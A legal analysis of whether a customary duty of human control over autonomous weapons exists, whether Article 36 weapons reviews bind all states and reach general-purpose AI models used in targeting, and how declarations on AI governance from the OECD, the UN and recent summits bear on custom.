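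For AI-enabled weapons, Heller's reading would include Libya, where a Turkish drone may have attacked without supervision, and Armenia, whose forces Azerbaijan attacked with Israeli loitering munitions in 2020. Armenia and the State of Palestine both co-sponsored the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). But countries that suffer these attacks do not all take the same position. Ukraine, which is both a target of drones and a leading developer of them, abstained on the 2024 resolution.

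Even if courts accepted Heller's reading, it might do little to help a rule on human control become custom. Counting Armenia as specially affected would give it a say without taking one away from the United States. If every specially affected state has a veto, adding more of them makes custom harder to form. The reading helps only if judges weigh these states against each other, so that support from states harmed by the weapons can offset opposition from states that make them.

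It could also stop armies from claiming that a few seconds of supervision has become the accepted legal standard, but they may not need that claim. In its comments to the Commission, the United States pointed out that states may act freely where no rule restricts them, without first proving a customary right.

### Escaping a rule that forms anyway

Lawyers usually trace the persistent objector rule to the ICJ's 1951 judgment on Norway's fishing waters. The Court found no general ten-mile limit for bays, and said that such a limit would not have applied to Norway anyway because Norway had always opposed it. Under the International Law Commission's conclusion 15, a state seeking an exemption must object while the rule is forming, express the objection clearly, make it known to other states and maintain it persistently.

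An abstention alone does not count as an objection, because a state can abstain for many reasons. An instruction that never leaves a defence ministry does not count either. An objection made only after the rule has formed is too late, although, as Israel remarked, it is difficult to recognise exactly when that happens.

Governments disagreed most about the requirement that objections be persistent. The Netherlands thought that one clear objection during the formative period should last until the state changed its position, and recorded its own "persistent objection" to the requirement. Israel wanted the withdrawal of an objection to be explicit, so that nobody could infer it from silence. The draft commentary had suggested that an objector might need to repeat its objection at a conference where other states reaffirm the rule. The United States asked the Commission to delete this example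 because delegations may stay silent for political or practical reasons.

In the American view, a state that stayed silent when the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons adopted its elements in September 2026 has not given up an earlier objection. A court might decide that it has, since the meeting was about the rule at issue, although the group adopted the elements without prejudice to later discussions.

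It is also unclear how firmly the persistent objector rule is established. Singapore considered it existing law and the Nordic countries welcomed it, but South Korea called it one of the most controversial issues in the theory of custom. According to the United Nations record of a 2018 debate, several members of the Commission thought the rule went beyond their task of identifying custom. In 1985, the American scholar Ted Stein reported finding no state that had claimed or granted such an exemption outside the Norwegian case and an earlier one between Colombia and Peru. The ICJ didn't need the exemption to decide either case, because it had already found no general rule. Another difficulty is that custom binds newly independent countries, which never had a chance to object.

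Some governments wanted the exemption to depend on the kind of rule. The Nordic countries asked for particular attention to fundamental rules that protect individuals, which could include a duty of human control. Belarus suggested that an objection should fail if most other states contest it for reasons important to the international community. That test might defeat an objection by Belarus itself, which has voted against every General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons.

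### Rules that allow no exemption

A state cannot exempt itself from a peremptory norm (*jus cogens*) by objecting to it. States as a whole accept that nobody may depart from this kind of rule, such as the ban on genocide.

The United States learned this in a dispute over the death penalty. In 1987 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which hears complaints against countries in the Americas, considered the executions of two people for crimes they committed at seventeen. It said that even if a customary ban existed on executing people for crimes committed under eighteen, it would not apply to the United States, which had protested against it. In 2002 the Commission considered the case of Michael Domingues, whom a Nevada court had sentenced to death for murders he committed at sixteen. It held that the ban was now peremptory, so the American objection no longer made any difference.

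The International Law Commission concluded in 2022 that the persistent objector rule does not apply to peremptory norms. Its list of examples of these norms includes "the basic rules of international humanitarian law". New Zealand had wanted the Commission to state this limit in its 2018 conclusions on custom, but the Commission left the question to its separate project on peremptory norms.

Human control is not on that list, and it could hardly be peremptory while states still dispute whether it is a customary rule. But an objector is still bound by the ban on attacking civilians. If a court decided that obeying this ban requires a person to make certain judgements, the objector would have to have a person make them too, even if it had objected to a rule on human control.

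### What the five governments object to

An objection can block a rule or create an exemption only if it is directed at that rule. Governments that vote against a UN text on autonomous weapons may be objecting to something else, such as the forum where states are discussing the issue. The table separates these grounds for the five governments. In most of their objections, the forum matters more than one would guess from the votes.

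| State | A human role in the use of force | A new legal duty | The forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Accepts "human judgment", resists "control" | Prefers voluntary norms | Rejects UN control of AI, but takes part in the CCW |
| Russia | Accepts it if each state chooses the form | Considers existing law sufficient | Wants the CCW, by consensus |
| India | Accepts it | Has not supported a new treaty | Wants the CCW |
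| Israel | Accepts human judgement | Considers existing law sufficient | Wants the CCW |
| China | Accepts it in general terms | Open to a treaty on a narrow class of weapons | Wants the CCW |

Russia has the clearest record of opposition, as the only one of the five to vote no every year from 2023 to 2025. Its delegate explained the 2025 vote on military AI in a speech on 6 November (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). The delegate said that the sponsors were promoting "an exclusively Western approach" based on responsible use, and that the criteria for such use (human-centred, reliable and trustworthy) were unknown to humanitarian law. Russia also said that AI could reduce errors in weapons, and that states could discuss it in the UN Disarmament Commission at no extra cost.

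The remark about unknown criteria is an objection to a rule's legal status, and it would help Russia resist a duty to use "responsible" or "human-centred" AI. It would help much less against a general duty of human control, which Russia has accepted in its Geneva papers and wants to define for itself. *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) reports that even Russia's move that delayed the November 2026 review conference concerned observers' rights. On the substance, Russia repeated there that existing law is enough, Jurist reported.

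India opposed the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons because it considered the CCW the right forum for the subject. An Indian diplomat, Amandeep Singh Gill, had chaired the CCW's expert group in its first two years. India voted for the 2025 resolution on military AI but abstained on two paragraphs. Its delegate explained that humanitarian law governs armed conflict and that India "does not accept obligations arising out of international human rights law" in that context. This is a clear legal objection because it identifies the body of law, the situation and the obligation that India rejects. India has said nothing comparable about human control.

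Israel moved from abstaining to voting no in 2025. In November 2026 it opposed binding rules, along with the United States and Russia, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Israel has long argued in Geneva that existing law is enough and that human judgement will remain part of how armies use autonomous weapons. It could claim an exemption from new treaty-like limits, but it would find it harder to claim that no human judgement is necessary.

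China has the weakest claim to an exemption. It told the Commission that a state need not repeat an "unequivocal opposition" it has already expressed, but it has never expressed such opposition to human control. Its Geneva papers accept human control. However, their narrow definitions limit what China has accepted, and a court could not treat its abstentions as consent.

Iran, which is not one of the five governments, has come closer than any of them to denying that the law applies at all. In the November 2025 meeting, its delegate called it premature to say that humanitarian law and human rights law fully apply to AI.

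### The American change of vote

The United States voted for the first resolution on military AI in 2024 and against the second a year later. The second resolution added three days of talks, which governments, companies, academics and campaigners could attend. UN officials would then write a factual summary. The UN secretariat estimated the extra cost at $77,600.

The American delegate said that the Trump administration would reject all efforts by the UN "to assert control over AI". The delegate argued that the resolution risked leading towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology and over American soldiers, and that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The United States would, however, gladly discuss the subject with other countries elsewhere, the delegate said. Klare connects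 this position with President Trump's call for American dominance in AI.

In 2025 the United States objected to UN involvement in AI specifically. Neither cost nor a general dislike of UN forums explains the change. At the same meeting, the United States joined the consensus on a permanent UN body for security in information technology, a related subject, although the secretariat expected the body to cost almost a million dollars in 2026. The American delegate thanked the sponsors, while listing the paragraphs of an earlier report from which the United States dissociated itself.

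Three days of discussion cannot bind anyone, so the regime the United States feared was a long way off. But its worry had some basis, because governments often start with informal exchanges, move on to agreed principles and then argue that the principles express law. A state that wants to prevent this has reason to object early, while the text is still harmless.

A court, though, would find little in the speech that bears on human control. The delegate did not deny that people should control weapons, and cited the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons and its ethical principles for AI as evidence that the United States sets the "gold standard". This supports the view that Washington treats human judgement as its own policy. The only clearly legal objection was to human rights law, which the United States, like India, refused to accept as relevant to the subject.

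The United States' earlier vote in favour does not prevent it from later objecting to a duty of human control, because the text never contained one. Mexico voted for the 2025 version but complained of "resistance" to including clear references to human control, and Egypt, another supporter, warned against diluting them. A better basis for a US exemption is the country's long resistance to the word "control" and its preference for voluntary norms, which, according to Jurist, it expressed again at the 2026 review conference.

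### What a court could find

A court could not find a customary duty of human control today, and it would not need the doctrine of specially affected states to reach that conclusion. Even the supporters of the resolutions have not declared such a duty, and practice is too mixed to establish one on its own.

The doctrine would become decisive if the supporters declared a duty and changed how their armies operate. The Commission accepts that a rule can form despite a persistent objector, but not if a "substantial number" of states object. Five or six objectors out of 193 are not a substantial number. If judges gave special weight to the countries that build and use autonomous weapons, as Israel and the Netherlands proposed in 2018, American, Russian and Israeli opposition would probably stop the rule from forming. Otherwise, the rule could form, and those three states would have to rely on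 exemptions. Support from Britain and France, which backed the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, would then be important evidence that advanced armed forces can accept the rule.

Russia and the United States could probably exempt themselves from a detailed standard, such as a duty to supervise every attack in real time, because they have openly resisted anything so specific. Objecting to the General Assembly as a forum would not exempt a state, since it could want talks in Geneva and still accept the rule.

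A more modest duty requiring a person to make a genuine legal judgement before launching a weapon would meet much less resistance. None of the five governments has clearly rejected it, and in 2019 all five joined the CCW consensus that human judgement is essential to using these weapons lawfully.

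## Are Article 36 weapons reviews custom, and do they reach general-purpose AI?

In 2019 those five governments also accepted, in another of the CCW's guiding principles, that states must determine whether a new weapon is lawful, in wording that came from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. Under that article, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine "whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other international law that binds that state. If this duty is also custom, it binds states outside the Protocol and could require every army to check whether its military AI is legal before using it.

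In the 1970s, some governments proposed an international body to assess new weapons, but the idea did not win wide support (Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, Lieber Institute, 2025). Each state therefore judges its own weapons. Jevglevskaja (2017), in *Legal Review of New Weapons*, concluded from the drafting records that West Germany and Britain were the main states behind Article 36, and that German rules dating from 1961 may have been its model.

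The Protocol had 174 parties when *Customary International Humanitarian Law and Article 36 of Additional Protocol I* (2022) appeared. The parties include Britain, France, Russia, China and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye, which all make armed drones, have not joined.

### From request to decision

A 2006 ICRC guide describes how a review should work. Later writers still rely on it, and the ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I* reproduces it in part. The office developing or buying a weapon asks for a review at the design stage, again while it tests prototypes, and in any case before anyone signs a contract. The reviewer is usually a lawyer or a committee in the defence ministry. The office gives the reviewer the weapon's technical description, its accuracy and failure rate, the area it affects, and evidence about the injuries and environmental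 damage it would cause. The reviewer should also be able to demand more information and order more tests.

The reviewer first checks whether a treaty or custom bans or restricts the weapon, as they do for poison gas. If not, the reviewer asks whether its normal use would break the general rules, for example because nobody can aim it at a specific target. If no rule covers the weapon, the ICRC wants the reviewer to consider the Martens Clause, but Buchan (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that state practice does not support treating the clause as a separate test. Reviewers don't have to consider every possible misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon.

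A reviewer can also approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan, a law professor at Reading, imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that accurately tells soldiers from civilians at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse otherwise. The reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist of when they may use it. The ICRC thinks a state must stop developing or buying a weapon that the reviewer finds unlawful. The state need not publish the findings, although other parties to the Protocol may ask how its procedure works.

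### Must every state review its weapons?

The ICRC argues mainly from logic that all states must carry out weapons reviews. No state may use unlawful weapons, so a state that takes this ban seriously has to find out whether its weapons are lawful. The ICRC's guide says only that the duty "arguably" applies to all states.

The ICJ reasoned similarly about environmental assessments in *Pulp Mills*. But it said that those assessments had gained wide acceptance among states, and it would be hard to say the same about weapons reviews. Without that acceptance, the argument shows only that a careful government would review its weapons. A government that never reviewed its weapons, but happened to buy only lawful ones, would not have broken the ban on unlawful weapons.

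Other lawyers rely on Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions of 1949, in which nearly every state has promised to respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, read this as a duty of due diligence, and say a state that fields military AI without checking its legality has not taken a reasonable step to prevent violations. The ICRC has taken a similar view since at least 2019. Buchan agrees that Article 1 requires a check before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but says it requires less than Article 36. Article 36 applies from the first study of a weapon and covers all international law that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law, whereas Article 1 concerns only humanitarian law.

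The lawyer Natalia Jevglevskaja makes the most detailed case against a customary duty to review weapons in *Weapons Review Obligation under Customary International Law* (2021), a chapter of her book on weapons reviews. Applying the ordinary test for custom, she finds no extensive and virtually uniform practice of reviewing weapons from the earliest stage out of a sense of legal obligation, and so no customary rule matching Article 36. She also rejects the narrower claim that custom requires a review before a weapon enters service, because practice and opinio juris are lacking for that too.

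The Lieber Institute's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* lists the weapons lawyer William Boothby and an expert manual on air and missile warfare among the supporters of the narrower claim. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* of 2017, in which international lawyers set out how existing law applies to cyber operations, takes a middle position. Under its Rule 110, all states must ensure that the cyber means of warfare they acquire or use comply with the law of armed conflict, but only parties to the Protocol must carry out the full Article 36 determination. Most of the Tallinn experts thought a legal adviser's advice to a commander could replace a formal review.

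The middle position is the easiest to defend, largely because it requires little of states. A duty to ensure that weapons are lawful follows from the rules on weapons themselves, so establishing it doesn't require a separate state practice of conducting reviews. But the duty doesn't specify when a state must check, who must do it or what evidence they must examine. An army could meet it with a brief conversation between a commander and a lawyer, which may be enough for a new rifle but probably not for a machine-learning system.

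### What states do

Few states are known to carry out reviews. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019) put the number at fewer than 20. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, found in 2015 that the vast majority of states had no review procedure. Fourteen countries were the main participants in a British forum on reviews that year, according to the UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016).

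These figures may be too low, because governments usually classify their reviews. But a government can keep its review of a particular missile secret and still publish its procedure, as Australia did in 2024. Small countries also can't easily say that they never had a weapon to review. Belgium, for example, reviews every weapon that is new to its own arsenal, as one of its officers explained on an ICRC blog, and almost every army has acquired a weapon that was new to it.

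Many parties to the Protocol are therefore probably in breach of Article 36, but it is hard to find another government that has complained. On the reasoning of the *Nicaragua* judgment, breaches need not weaken a rule if other states treat them as breaches, but silence from those states does much less to support the rule.

Buchan explains a further difficulty, the Baxter paradox, named after the American judge Richard Baxter. When nearly every state joins a treaty, few are left outside whose conduct could show that the rule is also custom. Courts have sometimes treated very wide membership as evidence in itself, and Buchan notes that this is more persuasive when successive treaties contain the same duty. He cites the St Petersburg declaration of 1868 as an earlier instance of the duty. This overstates the declaration, whose parties promised only to seek an understanding if someone made a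 precise proposal about future improvements in weapons.

The practice of states outside the Protocol is more revealing, but Buchan knows of only two that review new weapons, the United States and Israel. The Pentagon has required legal reviews since 1974, three years before states adopted Article 36, so it cannot have introduced them to comply with the treaty. But its law of war manual attributes the requirement to "DoD policy". Israel told the CCW in 2016 that reviewing new weapons was "the best instrument" for ensuring that a state used only lawful ones, without calling it a duty. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE says that Israel has not adopted review procedures, so the United States may be the only one of the two that reviews.

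The CCW's 2019 guiding principle looks like better evidence because it repeats Article 36 almost word for word and says that states "must" make the determination, but it opens with "In accordance with States' obligations under international law". Each government that joined the consensus, including the United States, Israel and India, could therefore read it as referring to whatever obligations it already had. The United States evidently did, since a summary of the expert group's discussions published in 2021 records that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Its objections to a duty of human control were mostly about something else, but here it rejected the precise rule in question. If a customary duty to review ever formed, the United States would have a strong claim to be a persistent objector.

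Later CCW drafts are weaker. Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, states "in addition to their legal obligations, should" review autonomous weapons. This wording is odd for parties to the Protocol, which are already legally obliged to review them. Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) reports that participants in a January 2026 online consultation complained that the draft turned a duty into a recommendation. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked the group to delete the words about existing obligations so that the whole list could become binding.

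The chair described a similar dilemma that September over a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing. He said some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties (United Nations, transcript). He removed the paragraph. Legal reviews stayed in the text, which Armenia welcomed, but France pointed out that the text was not a treaty. So states have repeated the language of Article 36 many times without coming any closer to agreeing that it binds every state.

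The record best supports Jevglevskaja's conclusion that the Article 36 review requirement does not meet the test for custom. Most parties to the treaty seem to ignore the requirement, and the most active reviewer outside the treaty calls it policy.

### Weapon, means or method?

The United States reviews only "weapons or weapons systems", according to Buchan, whereas Article 36 also covers means and methods of warfare. If the whole article were custom, American forces would have to review some AI software that their own policy leaves out.

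The Protocol does not define "weapon", "means of warfare" or "method of warfare". Lawyers generally understand a weapon as an instrument for carrying out attacks, which the Protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary. A language model on a server is not a weapon in this sense. It could come closer if an army used it to break into enemy computers, since some governments, including Austria, France, Germany and Japan, accept that disabling a network or destroying data can be an attack.

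Software can also be part of a weapon system. For example, the Netherlands and Switzerland wrote in a 2017 paper for the CCW that an army installing a targeting sensor as a critical component of a missile system must consider the sensor when it reviews the missile. Buchan treats all of Israel's Iron Dome as one weapon system because an unbroken automatic process runs from detecting a rocket to intercepting it. A model that sends suggestions to an analyst is harder to fit into this category because a person must act on them before a bomb is dropped.

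Supporters of a wide review therefore usually rely on the word "means". Buchan adopts a 2003 definition by Justin McClelland, a British military lawyer, that covers equipment which is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force". SIPRI researchers Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen apply this to surveillance and say a system needs a review if it collects and processes information used in targeting.

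On this test, Buchan concludes that three Israeli programs used in Gaza are means of warfare: Lavender, Where's Daddy? and the Gospel. Where's Daddy? tracks suspects to their homes, and the Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Buchan reaches this conclusion even though people make the final decision. *JUSTICE* also argues that the Gospel requires a review. In Buchan's view, software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate falls outside the definition. But a bomber that cannot find its way has no offensive capability, so this exclusion depends heavily on the word "direct".

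Klaudia Klonowska, then at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues in *Article 36* (2021) that a decision-support system can be critical to a long chain of human and machine decisions even if it never fires anything. It thereby contributes to what she calls the "co-production of hostilities". Buchan reads her as saying that such systems may be means of warfare, but that Article 36 covers them as long as they are at least methods.

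Klonowska's approach has the advantage that nobody needs to prove that a piece of software is offensive equipment. A method is a way of fighting, and choosing targets with a machine's help is plainly one. But the Netherlands and Switzerland understand a method as the structural way an army uses its weapons, not the choices of individual soldiers. On that reading, an army that routinely builds its target lists with a model has adopted a method, but one officer who consults a chatbot probably hasn't.

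A 2022 post on an ICRC blog goes further and calls for reviews of all "technologies of warfare", because an army's choice of unarmed technology may affect its capabilities as much as its choice of weapons. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) proposes a test based on effects, under which AI that recognises targets is a means of warfare whether it runs in a missile, a drone or a data centre. The ICRC is the organisation most closely associated with reviews, but its position paper on autonomous weapons leaves decision-support systems aside and so does not settle whether they need review.

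Damian Copeland, an Australian military lawyer, proposed in 2024 that reviewers ask what a system does and whether international law regulates that function, instead of arguing about which category it belongs to. Goussac and Liivoja support this because too legalistic a reading of Article 36 can make reviews less useful. The approach is sensible advice for a defence ministry and avoids most borderline cases. But it does not show that states must review everything it would cover, and a government that wants a narrow duty can still point to the treaty's three terms.

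A general-purpose model is not a weapon, means or method of warfare when it leaves its developer, but the way an army uses it can make it a means or method. That makes it difficult to review under a procedure designed around purchases.

### From office assistant to target list

Suppose an army whose government has joined the Protocol buys access to a commercial language model in January. Staff use it to draft letters and summarise meetings. In June, intelligence officers start pasting in intercepted messages for it to summarise. In September, a headquarters connects the model to its database and asks it each morning to rank suspected enemy positions and fighters by importance. Officers choose targets from the list. In December, the company replaces the model with a newer version.

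Nobody had to review the purchase in January. Drafting letters has no direct impact on offensive capability, and Article 36 doesn't cover software merely because an army owns it. The company had no duty either, because Article 36 binds states. The state would have had to do a review if its defence ministry had paid the company to develop the model for intelligence work, since Buchan counts research that a state commissions as "study".

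By June the case is less clear. The model meets Boulanin and Verbruggen's test if the officers use the summaries to find targets, because it then processes information used in targeting, but not if they use them only to follow the enemy's politics. The same officers may do both in one afternoon, without making any decision that an outsider could identify as adopting a new means of warfare.

In September the duty clearly arises on both Buchan's test and Klonowska's, because the list directly affects whom the army attacks and has become part of the headquarters' routine. The army should have reviewed the system before the connection went live. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano write that software not originally made for military purposes should undergo review when a state acquires it for use in conflict. Buchan says that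 when a state is studying a system for police work, the review must begin as soon as officials determine that it has a military use. By analogy, the army cannot excuse the lack of a review by saying that it bought the model for a harmless purpose.

But it is unclear who would have asked for the review. In the ICRC's account, the office that develops, buys or modifies a weapon submits it to the reviewer. Here the purchase had ended eight months earlier, and intelligence staff who may never have heard of Article 36 created the new use. The ICRC's guide also suggests letting reviewers open a case on their own initiative, but they would first have to learn what the headquarters was doing. The British rule that any change in a system's use or capability triggers a further review would cover the September change, but it works only if the officers who change the use know the rule.

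The army's own government must do the review. It cannot rely on the company's assurances or on another country's approval, and Britain reviews equipment even if an ally already uses it. Most of the Tallinn experts would allow a lawyer at headquarters to do the review. Vestner and Borgesano note that Germany already reviews cyber tools alongside operational planning, and think this could be a model for AI. Buchan is more doubtful, because a commander and a legal adviser in the field may not understand a complex AI system or be able to reach anyone who does.

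The reviewer would find no specific ban on software that ranks targets. The harder question is whether the software makes the general rules of targeting more difficult to obey. If tests showed that the model was reliable on artillery positions but often mistook taxi drivers, who call many different numbers, for military couriers, the reviewer could approve it for artillery, forbid its use on people, and require an analyst to read the original messages before any strike. The headquarters' operating procedures would have to include those conditions.

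The main problem is getting reliable test results. Buchan warns that without a technical explanation, a good record at telling soldiers from civilians may be "more luck than judgement". The model's training data may not resemble this war, and an enemy who knows the army is using the model may plant messages to mislead it. Goussac and Liivoja add that companies hold much of the information a reviewer needs and may treat it as a trade secret. The ICRC advises states to obtain all relevant data before buying a weapon. An army that thought it was buying an office assistant would have had no reason to ask for this data, and its contract may not entitle it to the data now.

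Tests of the model alone would also miss part of the risk. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that decision-support systems work at a speed and scale that can overwhelm people's ability to verify targets, and that states should assess whether these systems are fit for purpose in the conditions in which soldiers use them. For the imaginary headquarters, this means testing the software together with tired officers who have sixty names to get through before breakfast. In *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) report that armed forces have already integrated language models into their work in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. They argue that human oversight there satisfies a formal requirement, but incentives and automation bias undermine it.

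### Does an update need a new review?

In December the model changes although the army has done nothing. Lawyers agree that a modified weapon can count as "new", but they draw the line in different places. The Tallinn experts require a review after "significant changes", but not after minor ones that leave the operational effects unchanged. Buchan's test is whether the change is material. A drone made lighter to save fuel needs no review, but defensive cyber software that gains the ability to strike back at an enemy's network does. The December 2025 draft of the CCW's expert group refers to modifications with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. In the ICRC's view, a new review is required if machine learning alters an autonomous weapon's selection or engagement functions.

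Australia has gone further and plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their life, including in service. Buchan thinks Article 36 does not require continuous review.

All these thresholds depend on knowing what has changed. An engineer can examine a modified drone and see that only its fuel consumption is different. But when a company retrains a language model to write better emails, it may also change how the model ranks suspected couriers, and neither the company nor the army will know until someone tests it. Deciding whether a review is necessary therefore requires much of the same testing as the review itself.

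An army could handle updates with little effort by having the company keep the approved version available and running the same test cases on each new version before switching. The old approval and its conditions would stand if the results barely changed, but the reviewer would look again if the new version mistook more taxi drivers for couriers. Article 36 does not set out such a scheme, but the scheme fits the idea of material change and would spare lawyers from reviewing every update.

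Goussac and Liivoja point out that armies increasingly buy AI as a service, which the supplier updates and retrains while the army uses it. They see this as a reason to rely on Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, because the duty to ensure respect for the law is not limited to new weapons or to the time before use. If they are right, it matters less whether the December version is "new". The army would have to take reasonable care throughout, including in June, when nobody could say whether it had acquired a means of warfare. This is probably the best legal argument for checking general-purpose models, but it leaves governments a lot of room to decide what care is reasonable.

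### Why a review does not supply human control

Goussac and Liivoja stress that weapons reviews help states comply with existing duties but do not create new ones or produce a shared understanding of what the existing ones mean. In their view, no national procedure can settle how much human involvement the law should require.

Two honest reviewers could therefore reach opposite results on the same weapon. A British reviewer who followed the 2022 defence paper would find an autonomous weapon unlawful if it lacked context-appropriate human involvement. Türkiye told the CCW in September 2026 that its references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL", and do not require constant direct control (United Nations, transcript). A Turkish reviewer who took that position would ask only whether the weapon complied with existing IHL.

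Reviewers can still demand human control in a particular case. Buchan says that if engineers cannot show that a system is predictable and secure, the reviewer may have to limit it to defence or to stable surroundings, or require direct human control at all times. But that requirement would be based on the technology's weaknesses, so a better system could pass without it.

Declarations on responsible AI don't fill the gap either. An Article 36 review determines whether a weapon breaks international law, so reviewers don't have to check it against ethical principles or political commitments such as the American declaration of 2023. Some governments let reviewers consider how the law is likely to develop because, according to Buchan, they don't want to pay for a weapon that a treaty may soon prohibit. Repeated declarations on human control might influence those reviewers long before any rule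 on human control became law.

If human control became a customary rule, parties to the Protocol would have to apply it in their Article 36 reviews as one of the "other" rules of international law. Buchan argues that states must also carry out a new review when their legal obligations change, so weapons already in service would have to be reviewed against the rule.

Reviews could in principle help form that rule too. If a defence ministry refused to buy a drone because international law required a person to approve its targets, and said so publicly, the refusal would be state practice and the reason would be opinio juris. Most governments keep both secret, so neither counts. Goussac and Liivoja think states could at least reveal when they conduct reviews and which standards they apply. Publishing the standards would be more useful, since a ministry would then have to say whether it regards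 human control as law or only as good policy.

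## Are declarations on general-purpose AI turning into law?

Defence ministries review weapons, but most AI is civilian. Companies offer general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, in almost every country, and no worldwide treaty governs how they build or release them. An army that uses AI must at least obey humanitarian law. A company deciding whether a new model is safe enough to sell is bound mainly by the laws of the places where it works and sells, and many of those places have no law on the subject. A customary rule would therefore change more for general-purpose AI than for military AI, but it would have less existing law to build on.

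### Who signed what

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental principles on AI in May 2019 and revised them in 2024. They are a recommendation, worded mainly with "should" and addressed largely to the people and companies that build or run AI. Under a clause added in 2024, for example, mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", to override, repair or switch off a system that risks causing undue harm. In June 2019 the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's.

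UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, followed in November 2021 with a recommendation on the ethics of AI, which its members adopted by acclamation. They agreed to apply it "on a voluntary basis", although UNESCO's constitution obliges them to report on what they have done about it. Britain held the first in a series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023, and other groups of governments have since issued their own texts.

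| Text | Key wording | Who joined | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2019 | Those who build or run AI "should" keep it safe and respect human rights | More than 40 governments | China, India, Russia |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | States apply it "on a voluntary basis" | All 193 members at the time | United States, then not a member |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Developers of the most advanced AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Russia |
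| General Assembly resolution 78/265, March 2024 | The Assembly "encourages" risk testing before deployment | Adopted without a vote | None |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Ministers intend to identify thresholds for severe risk | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | AI should be open, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy | About 60 countries, including China | United States, Britain |
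| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Secure and trustworthy AI, largely through voluntary schemes | 88 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | No leading AI power |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | United States, China, Britain |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance" with safety standards | Nine countries and nine companies | United States, China |

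Far more governments have signed vague texts than firm ones. The United States and China both signed the New Delhi declaration, which demanded little. Neither signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president published on 21 September with the names of 22 leaders. Four days later, Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) counted 26 countries behind it. The comparison is a little unfair, since leaders can still endorse the Call, and India invited far more governments than France did to its small meeting in November. But the United States and China, which build most of the leading models, have so far signed no text with firm wording.

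The Paris Declaration is also odd because heads of government and company chiefs signed it together. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine heads of government and nine company chiefs. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies the day after the meeting. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but his government did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. A text that companies and heads of government sign on the same terms is hard to treat as a statement of what states think international law requires.

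A UN advisory body reported in 2024 that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of the seven prominent AI initiatives it examined. Customary law needs practice from different regions, so the General Assembly, where every member is represented, is the most important place to look for it.

### A split at the United Nations

The United States proposed resolution 78/265, which covers only non-military AI, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote. The American ambassador presented it as a way of "closing the digital gap within and between nations", according to UN News' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). A lawyer looking for custom would start with this resolution because no government opposed it, but its wording is weak where it goes beyond existing law. The Assembly emphasized that human rights "must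 be respected, protected and promoted" throughout the life cycle of AI systems, which older law already required. It only encouraged states to promote the testing of AI before deployment and the reporting of incidents.

In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity, again by consensus and with American support. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* quotes China's ambassador, Fu Cong, calling the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum".

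That agreement didn't last. In August 2025 the Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, an earlier draft would have had governments negotiate a declaration of "common understandings" on AI governance. The final version replaced the declaration with summaries by the dialogue's co-chairs. This matters for custom because governments must agree to every line of a negotiated declaration, whereas a summary mainly reflects what the co-chairs heard.

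In February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on approving the panel's 40 members. Only Paraguay joined it in voting no (AP, 2026). The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (UNRIC, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*).

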